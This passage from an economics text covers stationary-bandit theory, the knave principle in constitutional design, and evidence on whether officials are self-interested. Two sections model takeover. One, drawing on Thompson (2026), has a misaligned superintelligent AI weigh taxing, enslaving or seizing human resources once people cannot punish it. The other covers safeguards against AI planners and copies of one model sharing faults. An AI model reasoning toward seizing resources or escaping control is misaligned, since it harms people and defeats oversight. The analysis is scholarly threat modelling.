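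Sánchez de la Sierra's results also only partly support Olson. All the groups taxed, and all usually guarded the mines they controlled. Foreign-linked groups provided security in 62% of the years, the same as regional militias. But only some groups left villagers better off. In his model, a ruler may care about the population as well as revenue, and the population gains more when he cares more. This brings back some of the benevolence that Olson's theory was meant to do without. Such concern does not fully explain the pattern, however. Regional militias account for the gain under militia rule, yet villagers regarded them as legitimate in only 20% of cases, against 17% for foreign-linked groups.

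A later study tested whether the time horizon matters. By 2009 rebels were taxing, administering and protecting remote Congolese villages. A military operation then made it impossible for them to go on taxing. *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues, 2025) found that this encouraged the rebels to plunder the people they had previously preferred to tax. An earlier version, *On the Ends of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues), concluded that armed groups hold back from arbitrary theft if, and only if, their future takings are secure. One operation cannot establish so general a rule, since rebels under attack may also have wanted revenge or needed supplies quickly. But the result is what Olson's theory predicts, and it suggests that removing a stationary bandit is dangerous for villagers if no one can protect them afterwards.

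### Do autocrats produce growth?

Olson expected autocracies to do well for a generation at most, because their success depends on one or two secure rulers. Some people argue that poor countries need a strong ruler, citing the many countries that were autocracies when their exceptionally fast growth began. The economist William Easterly criticised this reasoning in his 2011 paper *Benevolent Autocrats*. Growth rates vary more among autocracies than among democracies, so autocracies have many of the worst records as well as many of the best. Even if most periods of exceptional growth happened under autocrats, any given autocrat could still be unlikely to produce one.

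*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) compared 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Countries often become democracies after a slump, which can make democracy look like the cause of the slump or of the recovery, so the paper adjusted for each country's recent income and its lasting differences from other countries. It estimated that becoming a democracy raises income per person by about 20% in the long run, partly through more investment and schooling.

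That fits Olson's ranking of the two kinds of government, but it is only weak evidence for his explanation. Democracies may grow faster because they educate more people or change bad leaders more easily, whatever share of income the majority earns. The average also combines autocrats who expect to last with those who do not, and that distinction matters most in Olson's theory.

### When prosperity threatens the ruler

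In Olson's model a ruler gains whenever his country grows richer. Robinson (2001), in *When is a State Predatory?*, argued that development can also help a ruler's opponents remove him. Roads that carry goods to market, for example, make it easier to organise a revolt. In his model, public investment raises output but also the chance that another group takes power, so a ruling elite may invest too little in order to keep its position.

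Suppose that the autocrat in the tax example can repair the roads for a year at a cost of £5 million. The repairs raise that year's income by £12 million, of which he receives £6 million, a profit of £1 million. But better roads also raise his chance of losing power by one percentage point, and he collects £25 million a year. If he looks only one year ahead, the added risk costs him an expected £0.25 million, so he repairs the roads. If he is counting on ten years of revenue, it costs him £2.5 million, so he lets them decay. Here the more patient ruler governs worse, the opposite of Olson's conclusion.

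A larger income from power can have the same effect. If the ruler also has a mine worth £200 million a year, a one-percentage-point risk of losing a single year's income costs him £2.25 million on average, so even the ruler who looks only one year ahead stops repairing the roads. This is why Robinson expects predatory rule in countries that are rich in natural resources and poor in skills. He thinks it helps explain why elites in East Asia promoted development and elites in much of Africa did not. He also argues that the evidence on regimes does not support the claim that rulers with larger stakes or longer horizons govern better.

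Anyone using the stationary bandit model to judge a ruler therefore has to consider how secure the ruler is as well as how much he takes. An elite that cannot be overthrown has the incentives Olson describes, but one that education and good roads would endanger may prefer its subjects to stay poor. The Congo evidence does not settle whether insecure rulers behave this way, because it mostly concerns armed groups providing protection and collecting taxes, activities that do not necessarily make the groups easier to overthrow.

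### A misaligned AI as a stationary bandit

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson 2026) applies this reasoning to an AI far more capable than any human. Thompson assumes that the AI wants resources and is misaligned, in the sense that it gives no weight to human welfare. His example is an AI that makes paperclips and needs zinc that people own. If such an AI held power over a society, it would be a planner without benevolence. Thompson asks whether it would destroy the people or profit more by keeping them producing.

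He imagines humanity losing its defences one at a time. While people can punish the AI, it buys the zinc, provided that they would lose less by punishing it than by letting it steal. Once it is too strong to punish, people may still be able to move some of their production to a rival AI's territory. In that case, the local AI takes only part of the zinc and leaves them enough that they don't move.

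If there is no rival to flee to, the AI is in the position of Olson's autocrat. Let S be what it gets by taking everything once, T what it gets each year from a moderate tax, and s what it gets each year after a seizure, when people who have lost everything produce little. The AI's discount factor, written δ, is the value it places today on a unit it will receive next year. Taxing for ever is worth T / (1 − δ), and seizing everything is worth S + δs / (1 − δ). The AI prefers to tax when

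δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s).

With S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, the threshold discount factor is 60/90, or about 0.67. At a discount factor of 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and seizing is worth 190. At 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and seizing is worth 110, so the AI seizes everything.

Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to exceed this threshold easily, because it could back itself up and has no natural lifespan. But Olson's autocrats became short-sighted because they might lose power, and backups would not protect an AI against that. An AI that cared equally about every year, but saw more than a one-in-three chance each year that a rival or its human opponents would take control from it, would have an effective discount factor below 0.67. The threshold also rises with the size of the first haul. Seizing everything could yield many years' worth of accumulated wealth as well as this year's output. If S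 were 500, the AI would need a discount factor of 0.94.

Some researchers hope to make AI systems safer by giving them short-term goals, so that they have less reason to seek power or resist being switched off. Thompson uses the model to warn that such a system would have more reason to plunder if it did become powerful. That risk has to be weighed against how much short-term goals reduce the chance of a system becoming powerful.

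In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can produce just enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal, and offer to make more zinc if the AI pays in advance. The AI accepts if it is patient enough to wait for delivery. Thompson adapted this from a study of how people in west central Africa traded with bandits.

Thompson argues overall that the worst outcome can occur only if people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI is impatient. These conditions may well occur together. An AI strong enough to ignore every government could probably also stop people moving, and fear of a rival could make it impatient. Even without the worst outcome, people could be badly off. Thompson accepts that a patient AI might enslave people, and says that it would then feed them, educate them and give them medical care as far as this raised their output.

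### Would such an AI still need human output?

All of this assumes that people produce something the AI wants and cannot get more cheaply without them. Thompson defends the assumption with comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by trading with someone who is worse than you at everything, because it frees your time for more valuable work. Even if the AI could make zinc more efficiently than people, he argues, its computing power might be worth more in designing nanomachines, so it would leave zinc production to people.

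Comparative advantage shows that trade benefits both sides given what each owns, but not that a ruler who can take the other side's property would rather trade. Suppose a hectare of land can either grow food for a worker who makes three tonnes of zinc a year or hold solar panels for machines that make five. An AI ruler gains two tonnes a year by removing the worker, unless the computing power needed to run the machines would be worth more elsewhere than the extra zinc. That may be true while chips are scarce, but the AI could use some of what it seizes to build more chips.

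In his formula, Thompson keeps s below T because people who have been robbed produce little. But if the AI can put machines on the land it has seized, s rises.

| Value of a seizure (S) | Yearly tax (T) | Yearly income after a seizure (s) | Discount factor needed for taxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 10 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 40 | 30 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 40 | 39 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 40 | 45 | None is high enough |

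Once the AI can earn more by running machines on seized land than by taxing the people who lived there, it does better to take everything, however patient it is. Patience then makes things worse for people, because a patient AI gives more weight to the years of higher income. Olson noted a similar limit in human history. Hunter-gatherer bands had little reason to subjugate their neighbours, because captives could not produce enough surplus to make guarding them worthwhile. Those neighbours at least kept their land, whereas people might lose theirs if an AI could use it for something else.

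Automation could weaken a human ruler's encompassing interest in the same way, though wealth alone would not. A ruler with £200 million a year from automated factories still gains £1 million by repairing the road in the earlier example. He stops wanting to repair it if the factories make power so valuable that he cannot risk helping his opponents, as the mine did in Robinson's argument. He also loses interest in his subjects if their land or energy would earn him more in the factories than they pay in tax. The Congo study offers a small parallel. When coltan became more valuable, the armed groups that could tax it at the mines had revenue that did not depend on governing villagers, and they dismantled some of the tax offices and courts they had been running in the villages nearby.

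An AI would have a reason to protect people while it still relied on them to mine ore, repair power stations and make chips, and Thompson's model is most persuasive for that period. How long the period would last depends on how quickly machines could take over those jobs, and the model takes that speed as given.

Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs no human inputs. He thinks it would have little reason to steal. Its activities might harm people as a side effect, but he thinks they could then pay it to stop. However, an AI that has no use for human labour may still want the land, minerals and energy that people are using. And if it wants nothing that people own or make, they have nothing to pay it with.

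## Which motives to assume when writing rules for rulers

People write a constitution before they know who will govern under it. The Leviathan and stationary bandit models describe what a selfish ruler would do. The first ruler may be kinder than the ruler in either model, but his successor may not be. So a third way to check an argument that relies on a planner is to ask what its author assumes about the people who will hold the planner's powers, and whether the proposed rules would still work if that assumption were wrong.

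### Hume's knaves and Madison's angels

The best-known advice on which motives to assume in rulers is the knave principle, from the philosopher David Hume's *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741). Hume took from earlier writers the maxim that anyone designing a government should suppose every man to be a knave who pursues only his private interest. The design should then give the knave a private interest in serving the public. Otherwise, people's only protection is the goodwill of their rulers, which those writers counted as no protection at all.

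Hume found it strange "that a maxim should be true in politics, which is false in fact". He gave two reasons for following it anyway. A man acting alone cares about his honour, but a member of a party can count on his own side's approval for whatever helps it, and soon learns to ignore everyone else. Assemblies also decide by majority, so if 51 of 100 senators vote for their private interest, the law is the same as if all 100 had.

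Hume's main example was the House of Commons, which could have taken all power for itself because it alone granted money to the king. Hume thought it held back because the Crown had many well-paid offices to give away, and enough members hoped for one. Opponents called this corruption, but Hume replied that some degree of it was necessary to preserve the constitution. His safeguard against an overly powerful parliament therefore depended on letting the Crown buy influence over it, so a rule that prevents one kind of abuse can allow another.

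Alexander Hamilton took the maxim straight from Hume. James Madison made the same point in *The Federalist 51*, a newspaper essay of February 1788 defending the proposed American constitution. He wrote that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary", and that if angels governed, nobody would need to control the government. He regarded elections as the main control, but thought experience had shown the need for "auxiliary precautions". He wanted to give the members of each branch of government both the legal power to resist the other branches and a personal reason to use it. For example, a president who defends his veto out of pride also protects the public from the legislature, even if he doesn't intend to.

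Madison did not think that everyone was a knave. In *Economising on virtue*, the economists Geoffrey Brennan and Alan Hamlin (2000) quote another of his essays, in which he says that a constitution should aim first to find wise and virtuous rulers, and second to take precautions to keep them virtuous.

### The case for behavioural symmetry

In *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, a chapter of their 1985 book *The Reason of Rules*, Brennan and Buchanan gave the principle a modern defence. They began with behavioural symmetry, the requirement that people in government be modelled with the same motives as people in markets. They wanted this for the same reason that scientists change only one thing at a time in an experiment. If an economist assumes selfish brick buyers and a public-spirited treasury, and finds that the treasury does better for the town, the result may come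 entirely from the motives he assumed. Equally public-spirited buyers would have taken the smoke damage into account and stopped at 40,000 loads without any tax.

Symmetry allows the same person to act better in office than in business if the rules of office penalize bad conduct, but it excludes an unexplained change of character on taking office. Brennan and Buchanan knew that other scholars think people take on roles, acting as statesmen in parliament and as profit-seekers in a shop. They set that work aside and left its supporters to prove their case, so their argument for symmetry is about who bears the burden of proof.

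Symmetry, the assumption that people have the same motives in politics as in markets, does not imply that they are selfish. One can apply it and still assume that shopkeepers and ministers are both fairly decent. Tilley, Brennan and Munger (2025), in *Behavioral symmetry*, add that people should be modelled as primarily self-interested, a claim that needs a separate defence.

### Why rules should allow for knaves who may be rare

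Brennan and Buchanan defend writing rules as if officials were knaves, but their argument doesn't require officials to be knaves. They compare a constitution to a building contract. Someone who wants a house asks about a builder's reputation and won't hire one who seems likely to cheat. The buyer may still pay a lawyer to write a contract that treats the builder as a rogue, because the contract matters only if he turns out to be one. Whether the contract is worth the lawyer's fee is a separate question that depends on the costs.

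People often confuse the claim that officials are knaves with the claim that rules should hold up even if some officials are knaves. The first is about what people are like, and evidence about officials could refute it. The second is about risk, so it can be right even when nearly all officials are honest. Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013) credits Buchanan with the second claim, describing rules that work without requiring anyone to become a better person.

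Designing rules for the average official is not enough, because this underestimates the harm that officials do on average. Brennan and Buchanan showed this using monopolists who set prices, and their reasoning also works for the taxable good in the Leviathan example, where a tax of t pounds causes a welfare loss of t²/2. Suppose half of all rulers charge the Leviathan's £50 and half charge nothing. The average tax is £25, which would cause a loss of £312.50. But half the rulers cause a loss of £1,250 and the rest cause none, so the average loss is £625. If only one ruler in ten is a Leviathan, the average tax is £5, which would cause a loss of £12.50, but the true average loss is £125. The estimate based on the average ruler is half the true figure in the first case and a tenth in the second, so the error grows proportionally larger as Leviathans become rarer.

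They concluded that people comparing constitutions should assume worse conduct than they expect on average. This is weaker than Hume's maxim. With equal numbers of good and bad rulers, a single ruler who would cause the same loss as the average across them charges about £35, well above the average charge but well below the Leviathan's. The argument holds only if harm grows faster than misconduct. If an official pockets money, and ten thefts of £10 do as much harm as one of £100, the average is a fair guide.

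### When a safeguard is worth its cost

Suppose a knave in office costs the public £1,000, and a safeguard that stops him completely costs £20 for each official. If p is the chance that an official is a knave, the safeguard pays when

1,000p > 20,

which is when p exceeds 2%. A designer who thinks that 95 officials in 100 are honest should still adopt it.

The safeguard may also offend honest officials. Suppose each of them responds by withholding £30 worth of effort that they used to give freely. The safeguard then pays when

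1,000p > 20 + 30(1 − p),

which puts the threshold at 50/1,030, or about 4.9%. At a 3% chance of a knave, the safeguard saves £30 per official on average and costs £49.10, so the designer should now leave it out.

Brennan and Buchanan recognised another drawback of safeguards when they accepted that a proposed balanced-budget amendment to the United States constitution might sometimes stop far-sighted politicians from steadying the economy. If the safeguard in the example did not affect goodwill but prevented each honest official from doing £100 of good, the threshold would be about 10.9%.

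These thresholds are low enough that a small change in the estimate of p can change the conclusion, and the share of knaves in office may differ from their share in the population. Brennan and Buchanan compared political office to a monopoly sold at auction, where the highest bidder is likely to be the one who plans to exploit it most. Similarly, people who badly want power over others will fight harder for office than people who merely wish everyone well. The comparison gives a reason to expect a larger share of knaves in office but doesn't prove it, since voters can also reject candidates who seem too keen to win.

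### Can rules written for knaves produce them?

The main objection to the knave principle is that p may depend on the rules. Frey (1997), in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues*, argued that laws which convey distrust risk destroying people's goodwill towards the state. Economists call this crowding out. He accepted that a constitution has to be strict enough to deter exploitation, but objected to doing this through laws that convey distrust.

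Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001), in *Trusting Constitutions*, describe two ways crowding out can happen. People who feel that a rule controls them stop relying on their own reasons for behaving well. People who feel that nobody recognises their good intentions lose some self-respect, which makes them less willing to act on those intentions. Rules that people see as supporting them can have the opposite effect.

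The American economist Samuel Bowles has made a similar case at length. He argues that Hume and his successors assumed that incentives add to people's morals without changing them. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested that assumption in Haifa, where six day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of a service. But the fine was small, and a large one might have reduced lateness.

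Frey and colleagues compared tax evasion across Swiss cantons, which differ in how much say they give residents through public meetings, referendums and citizens' initiatives. They used data from 1965, 1970 and 1978 and controlled for audits, fines, tax rates, incomes and the share of older taxpayers. In the third of cantons with the strongest direct democracy, the share of income that people concealed was 7.7 percentage points below the average for all cantons, or about 1,600 francs less per taxpayer. In the third that relied most on elected representatives, it was four points above the average, or about 1,500 francs more. Differences in audits and fines had no statistically reliable effect.

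The Swiss results support the objection less than they seem to. Cantons did not get their constitutions at random, and trust among citizens may explain both the demand for referendums and the willingness to pay taxes. The study also concerns taxpayers, whereas the knave principle concerns people in power. Referendums are themselves a safeguard against knaves in office, because they let citizens overrule politicians. The results are therefore at least as consistent with trusting citizens while checking rulers as with trusting everyone.

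In a laboratory experiment by Bohnet, Frey and Steffen Huck, people kept their side of a contract when enforcement was strong or weak, but not when it was medium. Weak enforcement made people more trustworthy and medium enforcement made them less so. A moderate safeguard on public officials might likewise offend the honest ones without stopping the others.

The safeguard example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the safeguard still costs £20 but prevents only part of the damage a knave would do. The table gives the probability of a knave above which the safeguard is worth its cost, first if it changes nobody's character, and then if it turns one honest official in ten into a knave.

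| Share of a knave's damage prevented | Threshold if nobody's character changes | Threshold if one honest official in ten becomes a knave |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 80% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 4.0% | 12.7% |
| 20% | 10.0% | 35.7% |

A perfect safeguard can turn officials into knaves without doing harm, because the knaves can't do anything. A feeble one is worth having only if more than a third of officials are already knaves. Real safeguards are never perfect, and Frey and colleagues add that a loss of public spirit in one area can spread to others where no safeguard applies, which would further raise the share of knaves needed to justify a safeguard.

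It is less clear how often crowding out is this severe. Frey and Reto Jegen surveyed laboratory and field research and found compelling evidence that crowding out exists. They concluded that it can outweigh the ordinary effect of an incentive in specific cases, but a designer cannot assume that it will in any particular case.

### Safeguards that economise on virtue

Some critics think rules should not start by treating people as suspects. Julian Le Grand, a British scholar of social policy, calls public-spirited people knights and self-interested people knaves, and wants policies that appeal to both. The philosopher Philip Pettit recommends starting with rules that suit people who are willing to comply, and adding heavier penalties only after gentler measures fail. Pettit's approach does little harm to goodwill where most people are honest, but it is riskier where a single knave can do irreparable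 damage before the heavier penalties apply.

Brennan and Hamlin defend the older approach. Economising on virtue means designing institutions so that other motives, including self-interest, support good results alongside virtue. In *Economizing on virtue* (1995) and *Mechanisms and dispositional choice* (2000), they ask when such institutions weaken the virtue they are meant to save. They consider sanctions, which punish bad conduct, together with screening, which tries to put the right people in office. In their models, people choose what sort of person to be, knowing that both sanctions and screening are prone to error.

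Screening and sanctions can help or hinder each other. Suppose an office is worth £100 to whoever holds it, and a knave can make another £40 on the side. Screening gives an honest candidate a 60% chance of the office and a knave a 40% chance. Honesty is then worth £60 on average and knavery £56, so it pays slightly to be honest. If audits cut the knave's extra gains to £10, knavery is worth only £44, and the sanction has strengthened the reason to be honest. But if the people making appointments rely on the audits and stop looking into candidates' characters, everyone has a 50% chance. Honesty is then worth £50 and knavery £55, so the sanction has removed the financial reason to be honest, even though it insulted no one.

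A lack of safeguards can also wear away virtue. According to a review of Brennan and Hamlin's work published by the Independent Institute, an American think tank, this might well happen in offices whose holders can act without restraint. Brennan and Hamlin recommend familiar safeguards such as divided powers, two legislative chambers, federalism and regular elections. These apply to every office-holder whatever their record, so an honest official has less reason to take them as a personal accusation.

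Safeguards can also protect honest people from having to imitate dishonest ones. Brennan and Buchanan imagine people who value each dollar that someone else receives at ten cents. In their example, people gain little by cheating a cooperative partner but lose a lot by cooperating with a cheat, so they will cooperate only if they expect about 90% of the people they deal with to do the same. Government departments could face the same problem when they bid for money. A department that asks only for what it needs does badly if several others pad their requests, and may start padding its own. A check that stops the few who would pad anyway may therefore make it safe for the rest to be honest.

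### What suspicion an AI planner would call for

Behavioural symmetry is an assumption about the same people under different rules, so it does not carry over directly to a machine, but it does apply to the people who build and control one. An economist who assumes that a developer seeks profit when it sells software to shops has to assume the same when it sells a planner to a government. Symmetry also applies to the officials who write the planner's objective and the overseers who can correct it or switch it off, since they too are people in office.

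Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit distinguish direct alignment, which is whether an AI system accomplishes its operator's goals, from social alignment, which concerns the system's effects on larger groups and on society. If a system were perfectly aligned with a selfish operator, making it work better would make the result worse for everyone else. They conclude that society has to enforce existing norms on developers and operators and also write new ones for AI systems.

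The AI system itself differs from human officials in its motives. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal analysis, points out that AI agents arguably lack the self-interest that incentives for people rely on. A bonus is no use to a system that does not want money, and building in a desire for money could create the very conflicts of interest that the law tries to prevent. Madison's method has the same difficulty, since it relies on setting office-holders' ambitions against one another. Many failures would not involve a motive at all. For example, a customer-service agent might misstate a company's policy because the situation is unfamiliar.

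The cost argument still holds, because it requires only some chance that whoever holds power will do harm. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an AI planner has harmful aims, a 2% chance that its developer steers it for private gain and a 3% chance that its overseers do. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one is about 5.9%. A £20 safeguard against £1,000 of harm would save about £59 on average if it covered all three risks, but only £10 if it covered the AI system alone, which would not make it worth buying. The crowding-out objection still applies to the developer's staff and the overseers, who may resent being under suspicion. The evidence for it comes from people, so it gives little guidance on how an AI system would respond.

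Using one AI system in many offices would also make a majority of knaves more likely. If each of 100 senators independently has a 2% chance of being a knave, a knavish majority is practically impossible. If copies of one AI system with the same 2% chance fill all 100 seats, any fault is likely to be in every copy, so the chance of a knavish majority is close to 2%. The expected number of knaves is two in both cases. Madison wanted each department to have "a will of its own", with little say in choosing the members of the others. Departments run by copies of the same model would not meet that condition, however carefully the law divided their powers. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, argues more generally that the alignment of interacting AI agents depends on the institutions governing them as well as on each model, and proposes experiments to test different institutions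 on matched groups of agents.

Symmetry also applies to critics of an AI planner. A critic who counts a 5% chance of harmful aims against the system has to estimate, with equal suspicion, the chance that the ministers it would replace have harmful aims.

Madison's essay also gives a warning that applies even to rulers without ambition. He considered protecting minorities by giving power to "a will in the community independent of the majority", as hereditary monarchies do. He thought this protection precarious, because such a power might side with an unjust majority or turn against majority and minority alike. He preferred to keep all authority dependent on a society with so many competing groups that a majority could seldom unite behind something unjust. An AI planner insulated from politics to keep lobbyists away would be the kind of independent will he distrusted. If its aims were wrong,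 the competing groups Madison relied on could not stop it by voting.

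## Are officials in fact self-interested?

Rules written for knaves can be worth having even if knaves are rare, but predicting what a particular treasury or parliament will do requires knowing how its members really behave. Public choice writers complain that economists assume benevolence without evidence, and the same complaint can apply to assuming self-interest. So a fourth check on an argument about the planner is to test whether officials have the motive that the critic assumes instead of benevolence.

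### What the critics of public choice object to

In his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen attacked the assumption of self-interest by distinguishing two reasons for helping someone. The first, sympathy, is that another person's suffering upsets you and helping makes you feel better, which a theory of self-interest can explain. Sen used the word commitment for helping because you think you ought to, even though you expect to end up worse off. A theory that treats every choice as evidence of what benefits the chooser cannot account for commitment, which Sen thought mattered a good deal in paying for public goods and in people's motivation to work.

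Sen also saw that a theorist could make the theory true by definition. If a man's interests are whatever he chooses, he pursues them both when he gives away his savings and when he steals someone else's. Nothing he does could count against the theory, so nobody can use it to predict what he will do.

Other critics focused on politics. In a 1987 review of public choice theory and its evidence, the Australian economist John Quiggin argued that egoism explains political behaviour badly. The Swedish political scientist Leif Lewin reviewed the research on voters, politicians and officials in *Self-Interest and Public Interest in Western Politics* (1991). He reported that voters respond more to the state of the national economy than to their own finances, and found little support for the claim that officials always seek bigger budgets. Steven Kelman of Harvard thought the theory was wrong about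 government, and feared that teaching people to expect selfishness there would produce more of it. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, in *Greed, Chaos, and Governance* (1997), thought the evidence was too weak to justify rewriting public law on the assumption that statutes are bargains between lobbies.

In *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994), Donald Green and Ian Shapiro criticised the theory's use in political science. They argued that theorists often started from a known fact and built a model to produce it, relied on motives that nobody could measure, and chose cases that fitted their theories. They thought that few of the predictions that survived a proper test were new to political scientists.

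Some of these critics say the theory is false and others say it cannot be tested, and each complaint is right about a different version. The narrow version, that officials put money, power or re-election above everything else, can be false. The wide version, that officials pursue whatever they value, is true whatever they do, so nobody can use it to predict whether a treasury will charge £20 or £30 on a load of bricks. Writers go wrong when they defend the wide version and then draw conclusions that follow only from the narrow one.

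### The paradox of voting

The narrow version does worst at explaining why people vote. Anthony Downs raised the problem in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), and William Riker and Peter Ordeshook later put it into a formula. A person's gain from voting is

R = pB − C + D,

where p is the chance that one vote decides the election, B is what the voter gains if the better candidate wins, C is the cost of voting in time and trouble, and D is any satisfaction from the act itself, such as having done one's duty.

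Suppose that p is one in 10 million, that the better government would be worth £1,000 to the voter, and that voting takes half an hour, which the voter values at £5. Then pB is a hundredth of a penny, and the better government would have to be worth £50 million to the voter to justify the trip. If D is zero, hardly anyone should vote, yet around half the electorate or more usually turns out in national elections, a puzzle known as the paradox of voting. The theory does predict that some people will vote, because one vote would decide the result if everyone else stayed at home, but it does not predict that millions will.

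A large enough D removes the paradox, but adding a sense of duty after seeing the turnout explains nothing, because some value of D fits any turnout. Public spirit is a better explanation because we can check whether the amount required is plausible. Suppose the better government is worth an average of £100 to each of 20 million people. A one in 10 million chance of electing it is then worth £200 to them in total, so a voter who values a stranger's pound as much as 2.5p of his own has a reason to vote. But many people also vote in places where one party is sure to win and p is far smaller than this, so duty or habit must explain some of the turnout.

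The formula also implies that someone who would lose £1,000 from a tax rise gives up only a hundredth of a penny, on average, by voting for it. Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky concluded that people use their votes to express what they approve of and give little thought to what they would gain. That does not make voters benevolent, since they lose as little by voting out of spite as out of generosity.

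### Whose views do legislators vote for?

Legislators have more at stake than voters do, because they might lose their seats over an unpopular vote. Joseph Kalt and Mark Zupan (1984) studied US senators' votes on regulating strip mining for coal, for which they could estimate who in each state stood to gain or lose. They compared the influence of those interests with that of each senator's ideology, which they measured using a lobby group's ratings of senators' votes on other subjects. To separate ideology from constituents' interests, they removed the part of each rating that could be predicted from the state's characteristics. The remainder still helped a good deal to explain the strip-mining votes.

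The leftover part of a rating may also reflect unmeasured interests. Sam Peltzman argued in the same year that senators answer to the people who elected them, who differ from the average resident of the state. Accounting for this difference reduced the apparent role of ideology.

In *How Do Senators Vote?*, Levitt (1996) developed a method that did not require him to observe ideology. He estimated that voters' preferences receive only a quarter of the weight in a senator's decisions. The senator's own ideology has the most influence, and the national party line has some.

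All this work depends on knowing what constituents think about a particular law, which is hard to measure. *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* (Matsusaka, 2025) measures opinion using referendums. In 23 American states, citizens who collect enough signatures can force a public vote on a law that the legislature has just passed. Matsusaka compared 4,192 votes by state legislators, on 33 laws in 10 states, with the referendum results in their districts. Legislators voted with the majority of their district 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. When a legislator's ideology matched local opinion, the legislator voted with the district 93% of the time. When they conflicted, the legislator followed ideology 72% of the time.

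Alaska's 2000 law on hunting wolves from the air shows that some of these were not honest mistakes. Voters had banned it less than four years earlier. The legislature allowed it anyway, by 14 votes to 5 in the Senate and 27 to 11 in the House, and voters in 29 of the 40 House districts then rejected the new law.

If fear of losing office had driven these votes, legislators should have followed their districts more closely in marginal seats and less closely in a final term, when the law barred them from standing again. Matsusaka found no reliable sign of either. In their last term they agreed with their districts only 1.4 percentage points less often, a difference that could easily be due to chance. District opinion did have some effect, though. A legislator who opposed a law on ideological grounds was about 30 percentage points more likely to vote for it when 60% of the district supported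 it than when 40% did.

The laws in the sample were unusual because opponents had cared enough to challenge them. Agreement was 80% on laws that voters kept and 49% on those they repealed, so legislators probably represent their districts better on ordinary legislation. Also, the ideology scores come from legislators' past votes, which may already reflect pressure from parties or constituents.

These results are evidence against the idea that politicians put re-election first in every vote, but they do not show that legislators are benevolent planners. A legislator's ideology can be mistaken about what is good for society, and voting on principle against his district's wishes may harm the district. A single vote also rarely affects the next election much, so legislators too can usually vote on principle with little risk to their seats. We cannot infer from such votes how the same people would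 behave if they stood to gain money from a decision.

### Two industries that lost their protection

For decades, federal regulators in the United States decided which airlines and lorry firms could serve which routes, and controlled what they charged. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally seek out regulation and that regulators run it for those industries' benefit. The existing firms and their unionised workers gained a lot from high prices, while each passenger or shopper lost too little to make a fight worthwhile. According to the simple version of this theory, the firms' protection from competition should have lasted.

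Congress opened the airlines to competition in 1978 and did the same for much of the trucking industry in 1980. Most airlines had fought the change at first, and the truckers' association and the Teamsters union opposed it in trucking. Alfred Kahn, the economist who chaired the airline regulator, worked to remove his own agency's powers, whereas an official who wanted a bigger department would have tried to expand them. The agency closed a few years later.

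Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk, in *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985), gave much of the credit for deregulation to economists' arguments and to the politicians who took them up. Peltzman defended a more careful version of the interest-group theory in 1989, arguing that an industry stops supporting regulation once the profits from it are gone. Airlines could not compete on price, so they competed by offering more flights, and flying half-empty planes used up much of their gain from regulation. This explanation works less well for trucking, where licences to serve a route were still valuable when Congress acted.

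Deregulation also had organised supporters. Companies that shipped goods wanted cheaper freight, and United Airlines supported reform when its competitors opposed it. The case refutes the prediction that a protected industry always wins, but it does not show that interests were unimportant. Someone could say that Kahn was serving himself by seeking a reputation as a reformer, but that argument relies on the wide version of the theory.

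### Who chooses public service?

Officials might be more or less selfish than other people because of who applies for the job. Economists have tested this with games in which people can cheat undetected. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang (2014) asked 669 final-year students in Bangalore to roll a die 42 times in private and report each result, and paid them more for higher numbers. An honest student would have about a 1% chance of totaling 173 or more, but 34% of the students reported totals that high.

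Students whose totals were above the median were 6.3 percentage points more likely to want a government job. That estimate is not very precise, but a related one based on the size of each student's total was statistically stronger. Students who kept more of a sum they could have shared with a charity were also keener on government work. Hanna and Wang then ran the dice game with 165 government nurses, paying them in sweets. Nurses with totals above the median were about seven percentage points more likely to be absent during unannounced inspections, so the game seems to measure something that matters at work.

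The pattern ran the other way in Denmark, which international rankings usually place among the least corrupt countries. Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2018), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, recruited 862 students of law, economics and political science in Copenhagen. In each of 40 rounds, a student thought of a number, watched a die roll on the screen and then reported whether the guess had been right. Honest guessers are right one time in six. If a student claims Y correct guesses, the estimated share of rounds in which he cheated is

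6/5 × (Y/40 − 1/6),

so someone who claims 20 correct guesses probably cheated in about 40% of the rounds. Students who put public administration among their top two careers cheated 36% of the time on average, and the others cheated 46% of the time.

Pay may be part of the reason. Danish graduates start on about 5,000 kroner (roughly $830) a month less in public jobs than in private ones, and the students who cared most about pay also cheated more. Barfort and colleagues asked students which sector they would choose at various wage gaps. As public pay rose, the group choosing public jobs became less honest on average, and once public pay was at least 10,000 kroner above private pay, that group was less honest than the one choosing private jobs. These choices were hypothetical, but later records for 155 of the students showed that their stated preferences were a good predictor of the jobs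 they took.

Russia does not fit the pattern that India and Denmark suggest, in which corrupt governments attract dishonest people and clean governments attract honest ones. Transparency International ranked Russia as much more corrupt than India in 2018 (138th of 180 countries, against 78th). Yet *Self-Selection into Public Service When Corruption is Widespread* (Gans-Morse, Kalgin and colleagues, 2021) found that students at a leading Moscow university who wanted public jobs cheated and bribed less in experimental games, and gave more to charity, than those who wanted private jobs. At a regional university, students who wanted to be civil servants were less willing to bribe but more likely to cheat.

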